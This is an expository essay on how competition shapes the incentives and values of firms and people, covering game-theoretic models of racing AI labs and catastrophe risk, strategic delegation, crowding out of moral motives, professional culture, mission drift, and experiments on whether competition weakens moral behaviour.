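The advice to have fewer firms is open to doubt, because one of the three economists had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. How reckless they can be in equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player.

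### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

A company may race because it wants the prize or because most of the harm it risks would fall on others. The economist Li Gan tries to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan considers three labs developing AI over a dangerous period that begins when it can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Borrowing from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan supposes that racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

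A racing lab will accept another month's delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to keep if there is no catastrophe. In Gan's example the first term comes to 0.75% and the second to 7.5%. If the labs chose one speed together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because a month's delay for everyone costs nobody their place in the race.

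If being early no longer improves a lab's chance of the prize, the period lengthens from 18 months to 55 and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. A common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%, so removing the contest achieves 63 of the 69 percentage points of reduction that a common rule would. But if each lab first has to count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33% with the contest still running. Removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the total reduction. The contest and the uncounted hazard make each other worse, so there is no single correct way to divide the added risk between them.

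The contest's large share is also partly a result of the method. Gan fixed the speed of the race in advance and then chose the κ that would produce it, so the contest had to account for whatever the other terms didn't. Changing κ is more informative. If a head start matters half as much, the labs take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability discoveries immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger it shared in full, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late, keep some work private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

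*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a shared catastrophe, however large, does not deter competitors from deploying. The loss appears in every competitor's payoff, so it cancels out when each decides when to deploy. This makes sense if the catastrophe is just as likely whichever competitor goes first, but not if a developer can make it less likely by slowing down, as each of Gan's labs can.

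### Rivals who can see each other stop

In the models of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita and their co-authors, each competitor chooses once and cannot react to the others. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other. Each firm advances until it decides to stop for good, and every advance risks ending both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

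If two rival firms can each see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which it would want to stop if its rival had already stopped, because a firm that stops there can count on the other to follow. If there is a long delay before each finds out, a firm that stops may lose too much ground in the meantime, and both may race until disaster strikes. They are certain to do so if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop.

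Information about rivals is useful here because the firms can act on it, whereas teams in the 2013 race could use it only to decide when to gamble. More information isn't always better, though, because at moderate levels of trust, quicker detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which firms can pause and restart while safety research catches up at a steady rate. Both firms race when the danger is low, the leader waits when it is high, and either pattern can persist at levels in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced systems until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices.

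*Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Amodei agreed. Someone who cared only about staying ahead would gain nothing from a pause that left everyone's position unchanged, so the answers suggest that both men want something besides winning. But the evidence is weak, because supporting a pause that nobody expects to happen commits them to nothing.

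### Why owners might want a manager who hates losing

The theory of "strategic delegation" explains how an organisation can come to want to win even when its owners want only profit. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, showed that such owners can sometimes earn more by telling their managers to pursue something other than profit.

Take two firms, A and B, that make the same product and decide how much of it to produce. The margin on each unit, meaning its price minus the cost of making it, is 12 minus their total output. If they agreed to make 3 units each, the margin would be 6 and each would earn 18. But each could earn more by producing a little extra. If each maximises its own profit, both make 4 units, the margin falls to 4, and each earns 16.

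Now A's owner rewards her manager as if every unit sold brought in an extra 3 of profit. The actual pay can be small, since only the balance between sales and profit affects what the manager does. A's manager now wants to produce more, and B, knowing this, cuts back to avoid driving the price down further. A produces 6 units and B produces 3, and each unit earns a profit of 3. A earns 18, more than it would if its manager tried only to maximize profit, and B earns 9.

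B's owner can do the same. When each owner has chosen the best reward given the other's choice, the reward is 2.4 per unit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units at a margin of 2.4 and earns 11.52, down from the original 16. Neither owner would gain by going back alone. If A's owner told her manager to think only of profit again, A's earnings would fall to 10.24.

Each manager now behaves exactly as if every 1 the other firm earns were a loss of 0.50. If both went further and tried to maximise the difference between the two firms' profits, each would produce 6 units whatever the other did, and the margin and both profits would be zero.

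| What each firm's decision-maker pursues | Output of each firm | Margin | Profit of each firm | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two firms' joint profit | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Own profit | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| Own profit plus a reward for sales | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 46.08 |
| Own profit minus the rival's | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

The last column shows how much more customers were willing to pay than they actually paid. At every step customers gain more than the two firms lose, so the public is better off the more these managers want to beat each other. These firms compete by selling more at a lower price. In the race that Armstrong and his co-authors describe, the same wish to win makes teams take fewer precautions, which leaves everyone else worse off.

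Delegation works only if the rival knows about it and believes it. If B hadn't heard about the reward and kept making 4, A's 6 units would have earned 12, less than the 16 it gave up. B might also ignore a reward that A's owner could quietly cancel. A chief executive with a reputation for hating to lose may be more convincing, because the owner can't cancel a temperament. Vickers, Fershtman and Judd studied managers' aims and incentives, and did not test whether owners choose people this way. If owners do, their own values don't change, but control passes to people with different ones.

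### Selection for out-earning a neighbour

Firms might come to pursue relative success without anyone choosing it. In 1989 Mark Schaffer showed that when there are few firms, markets can fail to weed out those that don't maximise profit. Economists had often argued that markets remove such firms, whatever their managers think they are doing.

A and B again each make 4 units and earn 16. A then raises its output to 6, perhaps because its manager believes big firms do well. The margin falls to 2, so A earns 12 and B, still making 4, earns 8. A has lost 4, but its rival has lost 8. If investors put their money into whichever firm earned more, or the less successful firm copies the other, the habit of producing more will spread even though it made A poorer. It stops spreading only when both firms make 6 and earn nothing, because a firm that then raises or lowers its output does worse than its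 rival.

This depends on comparing A only with the firm it has harmed. Suppose there are a hundred towns with two firms each, and investors compare all 200. The aggressive firm earns 12 and its neighbour 8, but the other 198 earn 16 each. The aggressive firm is still first in its town but ranks 199th overall, so selection favours firms that look after their own profit. The few companies at the frontier of AI are more like the single pair than the 200 firms, because they sell to many of the same customers and seek money from many of the same investors.

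### When the push weakens or reverses

A's reward for sales paid off because B retreated. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, a price cut by one usually leads the other to cut too. Fershtman and Judd found that owners of such firms want managers who are less eager for sales than a profit-maximiser would be, so that both firms keep their prices up. (If the products are identical, price competition takes profits to zero even when managers simply maximise profit.) But selection can still favour undercutting if investors compare a firm only with its neighbour, because a small price cut costs the neighbour more than it costs the firm.

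Whether an AI company's owners should want an aggressive or a cautious leader therefore depends on how its rivals would respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. That would give even an owner who cared only about profit a reason to appoint a cautious leader. In Gan's model, rivals in a close race respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is worth more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times what a surviving lab keeps without it, where *N* is the number of labs. Any prize is large enough with two labs, but it has to be worth more than three times as much with three labs and more than eight times as much with four. Even where rivals do slow down in response, one lab's restraint achieves much less than the same restraint applied to every lab.

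Repeated dealings can also restrain rivalry. If A and B have agreed to make 3 each, either could make 4.5 and earn 20.25 that year instead of 18. But if the other firm responds by returning to 4 for good, the firm that cheated will earn only 16 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is more profitable as long as each firm values next year's profit at 53% or more of the same profit this year, as most businesses easily do. Cheating becomes more profitable if there is an even chance that one firm will win outright before next year, because next year's profit is then worth at most half as much. This matches Hirschman's view that trade softens people only when they expect to meet again. However, A's and B's customers would be better off if the agreement broke down.

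A growing market makes future profits more valuable. If profits grow by 20% a year, the 53% falls to 44%. Growth also makes it harder to drive a rival out. Suppose B needs to earn 10 a year to stay in business. Against a competitor that produces 6 units, the most it can earn is 9, so it closes. If twice as many people want the product and both firms double their output, B earns 18 and survives. But if only one firm can end up with the market, growth makes firms compete harder because the prize grows too. The two companies that spent 50 competing for a contract worth 100 would spend 100 on one worth 200.

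## How do incentives change what people and organisations want?

Most economic models of competition take what each person wants as given and then work out what they will do. Thomas Hobbes reasoned the same way in 1651, when he asked readers to imagine men who had sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) argues that economists have kept to this fiction and so have seldom asked how people come to want what they do. Bowles thinks people mostly acquire their wants unintentionally, as they acquire an accent.

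Bowles counts a want as new only if the person also acts on it in situations other than the one that produced it. A saleswoman who pressures customers because she is on commission has changed her behaviour, but not necessarily what she wants. If she starts pressuring her friends as well, her wants have probably changed too. Bowles describes five ways markets might change what people want, including through the tasks they give people and their influence on how children are raised. He admits that few of the five have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

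One of his examples comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger. A factory worker promoted to foreman has to give orders that clash with his old opinions, and Festinger expected him to resolve the clash by adopting the opinions of other foremen. In the early 1950s, Seymour Lieberman had surveyed workers at an American factory before and after some of them became foremen, and found that the new foremen had moved towards management's view. Eight of them later became ordinary workers again, and their opinions largely reverted. Eight is a small sample, but few studies have followed the same people before, during and after a pressure on their opinions. The foremen's new opinions may have been sincere and still have depended on the job.

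### When a fine becomes a price

A material incentive can weaken a moral motive, which economists call "crowding out". The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where Gneezy and Rustichini (2000, *A Fine is a Price*) counted late pick-ups for four weeks. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then began charging 10 shekels (just under $3) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. After twelve weeks they dropped the fine without explanation.

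| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

"A Fine Is a Price" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centres in Israel that began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed at about that level after the fine was removed. Parents may at first have seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a kindness that they should not abuse. The fine may then have led them to see it as a service they could buy, and they may have continued to see it that way after the fine ended.

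Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation in which nobody's values change. Parents did not know what a centre would do if they came late too often, and may have feared that it would exclude their child. They inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and still believed this after the fine ended. The economists say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. So when people do not go back to their old behaviour after a pressure lifts, they may simply have learned something about the consequences.

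Nick Brown, quoted in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), also finds it hard to believe that the study took place exactly as described. According to Brown, the economist Ariel Rubinstein had similar concerns and asked to speak to the centres' staff, but the authors said they had lost the list of names. In a follow-up, the managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a short draft, reports that lateness rose when the fine began and rose again when it ended. It rose most among the families who had been late most often to begin with. They may have learned most from the mild penalty, or had the most use for extra time.

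A fine can also work as intended. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents in 2013, and the average number of late pick-ups fell from 159 to 96 a month. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, credit the town's approach. Parents helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study covers only one town, and so many features differed from Haifa that it cannot show which of them mattered.

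Larger studies have looked for lasting moral damage and found little. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues followed 5,019 Swedes in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (2023). Of these, 1,131 had been offered about $24 for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The offer raised uptake by four percentage points. People offered the money were no less likely to take later doses without payment, give blood or feel a moral duty to be vaccinated, and the study was large enough to rule out even small harmful effects. However, *It Remains an Open Question Whether Financial Incentives for Vaccination Diminish Trust* points out that people already trusted the vaccine when the payments began, and that payment for a new vaccine might have made them suspicious.

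Payments for protecting the environment give a similar result. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combines experiments with 2,894 farmers, fishers and other people who live off natural resources. On average, payments increased conservation, and participants conserved no less after the payments stopped than before they began. The researchers warn that the experiments may be a poor guide to real programmes.

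People may cooperate less even when their motives haven't changed. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports laboratory experiments in which participants playing employers could offer wages and incentive contracts to others playing workers. Incentives reduced the effort that workers volunteered, mostly because employers who used them also offered lower wages. Workers still responded to a generous wage much as they had before.

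Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found crowding out to be pervasive in the experiments they surveyed, but in some cases incentives strengthened moral motives. Crowding out seems most likely when a small payment or penalty is introduced without explanation into a relationship that had relied on goodwill. None of these studies made people compete for a prize that only one could win, so they are relevant to competition only to the extent that it attaches money to things people used to do for other reasons.

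### Believing what it pays to believe

People can keep their principles but stop noticing when those principles apply. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argue that self-deception lets people act selfishly while believing that they have upheld their morals. They identify four things that make this easier. Euphemisms disguise what is happening, as when a company calls misleading accounts "aggressive". Small steps can lead people to do something they would have refused to do all at once. People also misjudge who or what caused a harm, and they find it hard to see beyond their own point of view. They expect ordinary ethics training to have only a limited effect because it ignores these habits, so a manager who has learned to reason about ethical problems may still fail to recognise one.

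*Stumbling into bad behavior* describes an experiment in which some participants faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement and others faced none. Those who could be fined cheated more. They saw the decision as financial, while participants who faced no fine saw it as ethical. The result resembles the one in Haifa, but here the researchers also had evidence of how people saw the choice.

The same self-interest can affect how people read evidence. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of students to read the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and bargain over the damages. Some students learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others afterwards. Among pairs who knew beforehand, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who found out later. Failing to agree cost both students money, so they probably believed their own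 arguments. Knowing their side changed how they read the file, even though they had been on that side for less than an hour.

Outside a laboratory, motivated reasoning is much harder to identify, because people often choose their side. An engineer at an arms company may have decided the trade was justified after she joined, or joined because she already thought so. Her belief may also be correct. A company that profits from staying in a dangerous race has an interest in concluding that its rivals are reckless, but they may still be reckless.

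### What people learn from a profession

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested whether bankers become less honest when they think of themselves as bankers. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks, and asked some about their work and the rest about their leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin in private and reported the results, and could gain up to $200 by lying.

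In a coin-tossing experiment, bankers who had first answered questions about their leisure reported winning 51.6% of tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting. Those who had answered questions about their work reported winning 58.2%. If the coins were fair, the bankers asked about work reported about one in six of their losing tosses as wins. A similar test on 133 people from other industries found no such difference.

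If the finding is right, the bankers' motives depended on which part of their lives they had in mind. They were honest when thinking about their hobbies, so banking had not made them dishonest in general. But Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, note that the bankers may have been conforming to the public's low opinion of them rather than to their industry's norms. Questions about work may also have made them think about money, or questions about leisure may have made the group asked about it more honest than usual.

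A larger study of 768 bankers at two commercial banks, one in the Asia-Pacific region and one in the Middle East, found no significant difference between those who had thought about work and those who had thought about leisure. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) says the researchers had approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks. Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019) reports the original team's reply that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to take part. The original subjects worked for a bank with several high-profile legal disputes. The effect may therefore exist at some troubled banks, but the evidence does not support a claim about bankers in general.

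The studies give even less support to the idea that competition was responsible. In both, participants kept their winnings only if they did well enough against somebody else. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) combined the results for 896 bankers and found that thinking about work did not make them care more about being the best at what they did. Bankers who cared more about being the best were no more likely to report wins.

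The evidence that training matters comes from much larger samples. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) examines what happens to pay when a chief executive with a business degree takes over a firm. Within five years, wages fall by 6% in the United States and 3% in Denmark, compared with firms whose chief executive has no such degree. Workers' share of the firm's income falls by five and three percentage points respectively. Output, investment and employment grow no faster. When new export opportunities bring in money, managers without business degrees pass some of it on to workers, while those with them do not.

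Firms that want to cut wages might hire managers who have business degrees, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked at cases where the previous manager had retired or died, because the firm was less likely to have chosen the timing. People who are reluctant to share profits might also choose to study business, so the economists looked at Danish students whose role models had influenced their choice of degree. They concluded that the degree itself was responsible. This assumes that the role models did not also pass on their own attitudes to pay.

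Wage data also cannot show whether managers' values changed. Managers may have come to think that workers have no claim on the profits, or they may have wanted to hold down wages all along and learned how to do it.

### Learning that one side's gain is another's loss

Some people treat a rival's success as bad news, even if they don't enjoy beating anyone, because they think gains for one group usually come at another's expense. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,400 Americans about this belief and about four generations of their family history. People with stronger zero-sum beliefs were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, but also tighter limits on immigration, so the belief isn't confined to one political party.

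Chinoy and colleagues trace zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person's gain is another's loss, partly to experience. People whose families had become better off or immigrated to the United States tended to hold this belief less strongly, and people with enslaved ancestors more strongly. In data from other countries, people who had grown up during rapid economic growth also saw life as less zero-sum. This fits the idea that people learn from their surroundings whether everyone can gain at once.

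These are correlations, and parents can pass on a belief to children who have had no experience that supports it. The survey questions were also about society in general, not business rivals. If the belief takes a childhood or several generations to form, a few years in a competitive industry may do little to instil it, though the industry can recruit people who already hold it.

### Who joins and who leaves

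The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that an organisation's character comes mainly from the people in it. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who don't fit leave. The staff become more alike, and the organisation's aims can shift without anyone deciding to change them or changing their own mind. In 1998 Schneider and colleagues studied about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and reported that managers in the same organisation had more similar personalities than expected by chance. This fits the theory, but managers might also become more alike by working together.

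Maréchal, who co-wrote the banker study, told Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* that the key question was whether banking makes people dishonest or attracts people who already are. The bankers who had thought about leisure were honest, which suggests that the job makes them dishonest. Andrej Gill, Matthias Heinz and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (2020). They had business and economics students play a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. Students who wanted to work in finance returned less, and so did those who, several years later, had taken jobs there. Employers did not screen them out. Both findings may be correct, because a banker can report coin tosses honestly and still be less generous than other people with money entrusted to him.

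The rewards a job offers affect who wants it. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that students in India who cheated on a dice task were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, where there is much less corruption to profit from, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite. They also estimated that raising public-sector pay there would attract more dishonest candidates, because those candidates cared most about money. Competing employers who bid up salaries to attract talented staff may therefore change the mix of people who apply, even if they don't intend to.

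### Investors, imitation and targets

An organisation that cannot survive without outside money has to satisfy whoever provides it. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed this idea in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). It is difficult to test because firms that seek investors differ from those that do not. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), by Shai Bernstein, addressed this problem by comparing American companies that had all applied to list on the stock market, some of which withdrew when share prices happened to fall soon afterwards. The companies that went ahead produced less influential inventions of their own, with citations to their patents falling by about 40%. Many of their best inventors left, those who stayed became less inventive, and the companies bought more technology from outside.

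Companies with particular values were probably no more likely than others to face falling share prices, so the listing itself probably caused the change. Bernstein measured invention, not ethics, but he shows how new owners can change what a company pursues and who stays.

Organisations also copy one another. In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become similar, even when it does not make them more efficient. Governments, funders and large customers impose the same requirements on all of them. Managers who are unsure what to do imitate organisations that appear successful. And professionals who trained at the same schools bring the same ideas wherever they work. Copying may partly explain the spread of managers with business degrees. Acemoglu and colleagues found that after one firm appointed such a manager, firms of similar size in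 the same region and industry became more likely to appoint one too.

Hospitals provide some of the clearest evidence of imitation. In the early 1990s, California began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Mark Duggan found in *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002) that non-profit hospitals pursued this money much more eagerly where many of the nearby hospitals were for-profit. In an earlier study, he found that private hospitals had attracted profitable poor patients away from public ones, and that the extra spending had not improved the health of the poor.

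Duggan found that differences in financial constraints did not explain his result, which suggests that the non-profit hospitals were copying their for-profit rivals and not just yielding to the financial pressure that Dewatripont and Tirole describe. But areas with many for-profit hospitals may differ in ways he could not measure, and the non-profits' managers may have been profit-minded before the rivals arrived.

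Targets can replace the goals they stand for. A school that wants its pupils to learn may reward teachers for raising test scores, because scores are easier to see than learning. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in 2003 that serious cheating on tests by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to small changes in incentives. Teachers who alter answer sheets presumably know that this teaches the children nothing, so the cheating is better evidence of a change in their conduct than of a change in their idea of education.

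People can also start to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for, which accounting researchers call "surrogation". In experiments published in 2012, Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler found that managers were more likely to confuse a measure with the strategy itself when their pay depended on that measure alone than when it depended on several. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, which combines forty years of research, finds that incentives better predict how much people produce, while interest in the work better predicts its quality. Rivals who compete on what outsiders can count may therefore neglect quality.

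Outside money, imitation and targets can contribute to mission drift, in which an organisation gradually replaces its founding purpose with the aims that keep it funded and growing. Microfinance, which began largely as small loans to the poor, is a standard example. Critics feared that lenders seeking profit would move to larger loans and richer customers. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm, 2010) used eleven years of data from lenders around the world and found that the average loan had not grown in the industry as a whole. Lenders with higher profits per customer did make larger loans, but so did those with higher costs. Loan size is also an imperfect measure of purpose, since a lender can charge poor customers very high interest on very small loans.

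### What slows the change

Ownership matters partly because it determines who benefits from extra money. Duggan's earlier study found that California's public hospitals hardly responded to the new payments, because local governments cut their subsidies as the money came in. Non-profit hospitals could keep the payments, and many pursued them. Managers of a non-profit can therefore still seek profits, even though no owner can take them.

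Foundations that control commercial companies, like those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, may provide more protection. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. They can evidently resist some short-term pressure, but that doesn't necessarily make them ethical.

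Professional norms could help people keep a value that their employer has an interest in weakening, but business degrees show that a profession can also spread the opposite attitude. Cohn and colleagues suggest an oath for bankers like the one doctors take, and say that nobody had yet tested whether it would work. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* reports an online experiment in which big lies became less common after an oath, but many people in every group examined still shirked or claimed the maximum number of heads in coin tosses, whether or not they had sworn to tell the truth. A well-known 2012 study reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom, but the journal retracted it in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data in one of its experiments.

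A law can keep people behaving a certain way for decades without making them want to continue once it is repealed. The Swiss canton of Vaud made voting compulsory from 1925 to 1948. Michael Bechtel, Dominik Hangartner and Lukas Schmid found that this raised turnout in national referendums by about 30 percentage points, but that the effect disappeared soon after the law did. This kind of law is valuable against competitive pressure because it works for as long as it is in force, but that also gives those under pressure a reason to lobby for its repeal.

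Staff can resist by leaving or by objecting. Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses those most likely to complain. A threat to resign can be powerful when staff are hard to replace, but actually leaving may speed up the change they objected to.

Employees who stay and speak out take a considerable risk. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the frauds that the company's own management did not reveal, employees exposed 17%, more than either auditors or the securities regulator did. In 82% of cases with a named whistleblower, that person reported being fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. The chance of a financial reward made a large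 difference. In health care, where American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

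## Do experiments show that competition weakens morals?

People who face fierce competition differ in many ways from people who don't, so it is hard to tell which differences the competition caused. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding at random who competes. On average, their experiments have found that competition makes people behave slightly less morally, but the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the competition and what they count as moral.

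### A mouse or ten euros

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), which set off much of the later research, gave 787 participants in Bonn, Germany, a choice between taking money and saving the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died.

In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46% of the people who decided alone took €10 and let a mouse die. Others decided in a market, where each seller had charge of a mouse and a buyer could offer the seller part of €20. If they agreed on a price, the mouse died and the buyer kept the rest of the money; otherwise the mouse lived and neither got anything. With one buyer and one seller, 72% of sellers were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that the figure was 76% with seven buyers and nine sellers. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

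Competition itself explains little of this change. The share who gave in had already risen from 46% to 72% in a market with one seller and one buyer, where the seller had no competitors. Adding more traders raised it by only four more points. The replacement argument, that someone else will sell if one seller refuses, also explains little of the change. A seller in the two-person market was certain to save a mouse by refusing, yet nearly as many gave in there as in the larger market.

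Prices also fell in the larger market, which Falk and Szech took as a further sign of moral decline. Matthias Sutter and colleagues objected in 2020 that prices can fall even if morals don't decline. When nine sellers compete for seven buyers, at least two won't make a sale, so the sellers who care least about the mice can undercut the others even if nobody's feelings have changed.

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao set up a laboratory market where sellers could offer a cheap product that cost an uninvolved person money, or a more expensive one that did less harm. Many Swiss participants kept making and buying the less harmful product, even when the economists increased competition among sellers. Still, buyers showed less concern for the uninvolved person than people who made a similar choice outside a market. Chinese and Swiss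 participants were about equally considerate outside the market, but the cheap, harmful product was more common in the Chinese markets. People may therefore behave differently in markets because of what they think is normal there, even if they care equally about others.

Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people in Bonn who decided alone had chosen only once, while the traders had repeated chances to make a deal. They reproduced the original difference, then found that it disappeared when people in both settings had the same number of chances. They concluded that repetition rather than the market had caused the apparent moral decline.

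Repetition could do this without any market or competitor. Suppose 46% of people take the money at the first offer, and each of the others has a 7% chance of giving in each time the offer is repeated. After nine more offers, 72% have taken the money. Competition could still matter outside the laboratory if it makes the same temptation return more often. A firm that refuses to shorten its safety tests this year may face the same choice next year, when a rival releases a new product.

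### Forty-five experiments at once

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each team designed an online experiment that compared the moral behaviour of people who had to compete and people who didn't. The teams could define competition and moral behaviour as they liked, but they had to offer real money and could not deceive participants. The coordinators received 95 designs and drew 50 at random, of which 45 went ahead. In January 2022 they randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each. The teams had registered their methods in advance and the coordinators reported every result, which prevented selective reporting.

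The designs varied widely. In one, participants solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10p for each correct answer. In the competitive version, they got another 70p if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent, so lying could help them win. In another, groups of 25 people competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen, and then each decided how much of a separate 50p to give to charity. In a third, participants competed only for a symbolic medal and then chose whether to raise or lower other people's earnings.

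Across all 45 experiments, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The average person who competed behaved better than about 47% of those who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. Seven experiments found a statistically significant harmful effect, two found a significant beneficial one, and the other 36 found no clear effect.

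The results also varied much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that even if every team had tested an unlimited number of people, the effects would have varied across designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. Once sampling error is included, 95% of experiments with 400 people would find an effect between a harm of 0.477 and a benefit of 0.308. If the results follow a bell curve, about one in three of these experiments would find that competition improves behaviour, even though its average effect is harmful.

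Recruiting more people for one experiment makes its result more precise, but only for one kind of competition and one kind of moral choice. Other kinds may still give a different result. Neither the mouse experiment nor any of the experiments that challenged it could therefore have settled whether competition weakens morals, however many people had taken part.

It is unclear which features of the designs made their results differ. In 26 of them, as with the puzzles, the moral choice affected a participant's chance of winning. Competition then gives people an extra reason to cheat, so they may cheat more without any change in their values. In the other 19, as with the sliders, the moral choice could not help anyone win. If people become less generous after a contest in these designs, the contest has affected their motives, at least for a few minutes. Huber and colleagues found no significant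 difference between the two groups, but they had limited statistical power to detect one. Whether the moral choice affected winning, the type of moral choice, and whether the prize was money together explained only 6% of the variation in results.

Even the small average effect is somewhat uncertain. In four experiments, participants dropped out of the competitive and non-competitive versions at noticeably different rates, which may have distorted the comparison. The average effect in the other 41 was 0.066. The teams also rated one another's designs, and the better-rated half did not show a statistically clear effect on its own.

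### Winners and losers

Isler (2023) suggested in *Does competition make us less moral?*, an article for The Conversation, that losing may do more harm than competing. Isler's team, one of the 45, had pairs of people play a number-guessing game and then gave each person a separate chance to be dishonest. Losers became 0.34 standard deviations less honest, while winners did not change. The team found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, and nobody had replicated it when Isler wrote.

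Amos Schurr and Ilana Ritov reported in 2016 that people who win a competition are more likely to cheat afterward. They told students that the best performers on an estimation task would win a pair of earbuds, but picked the winners at random, as Scientific American's *How Winning Leads to Cheating* explains. Some of the students then played a new partner for money by rolling two dice that only the roller could see. According to The Independent, winners reported an average of almost 9 and losers about 6.5, when honest reports should average about 7. *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2022) repeated the dice game with 259 people (a figure from Lab Manager) and found no link between cheating and either winning or losing.

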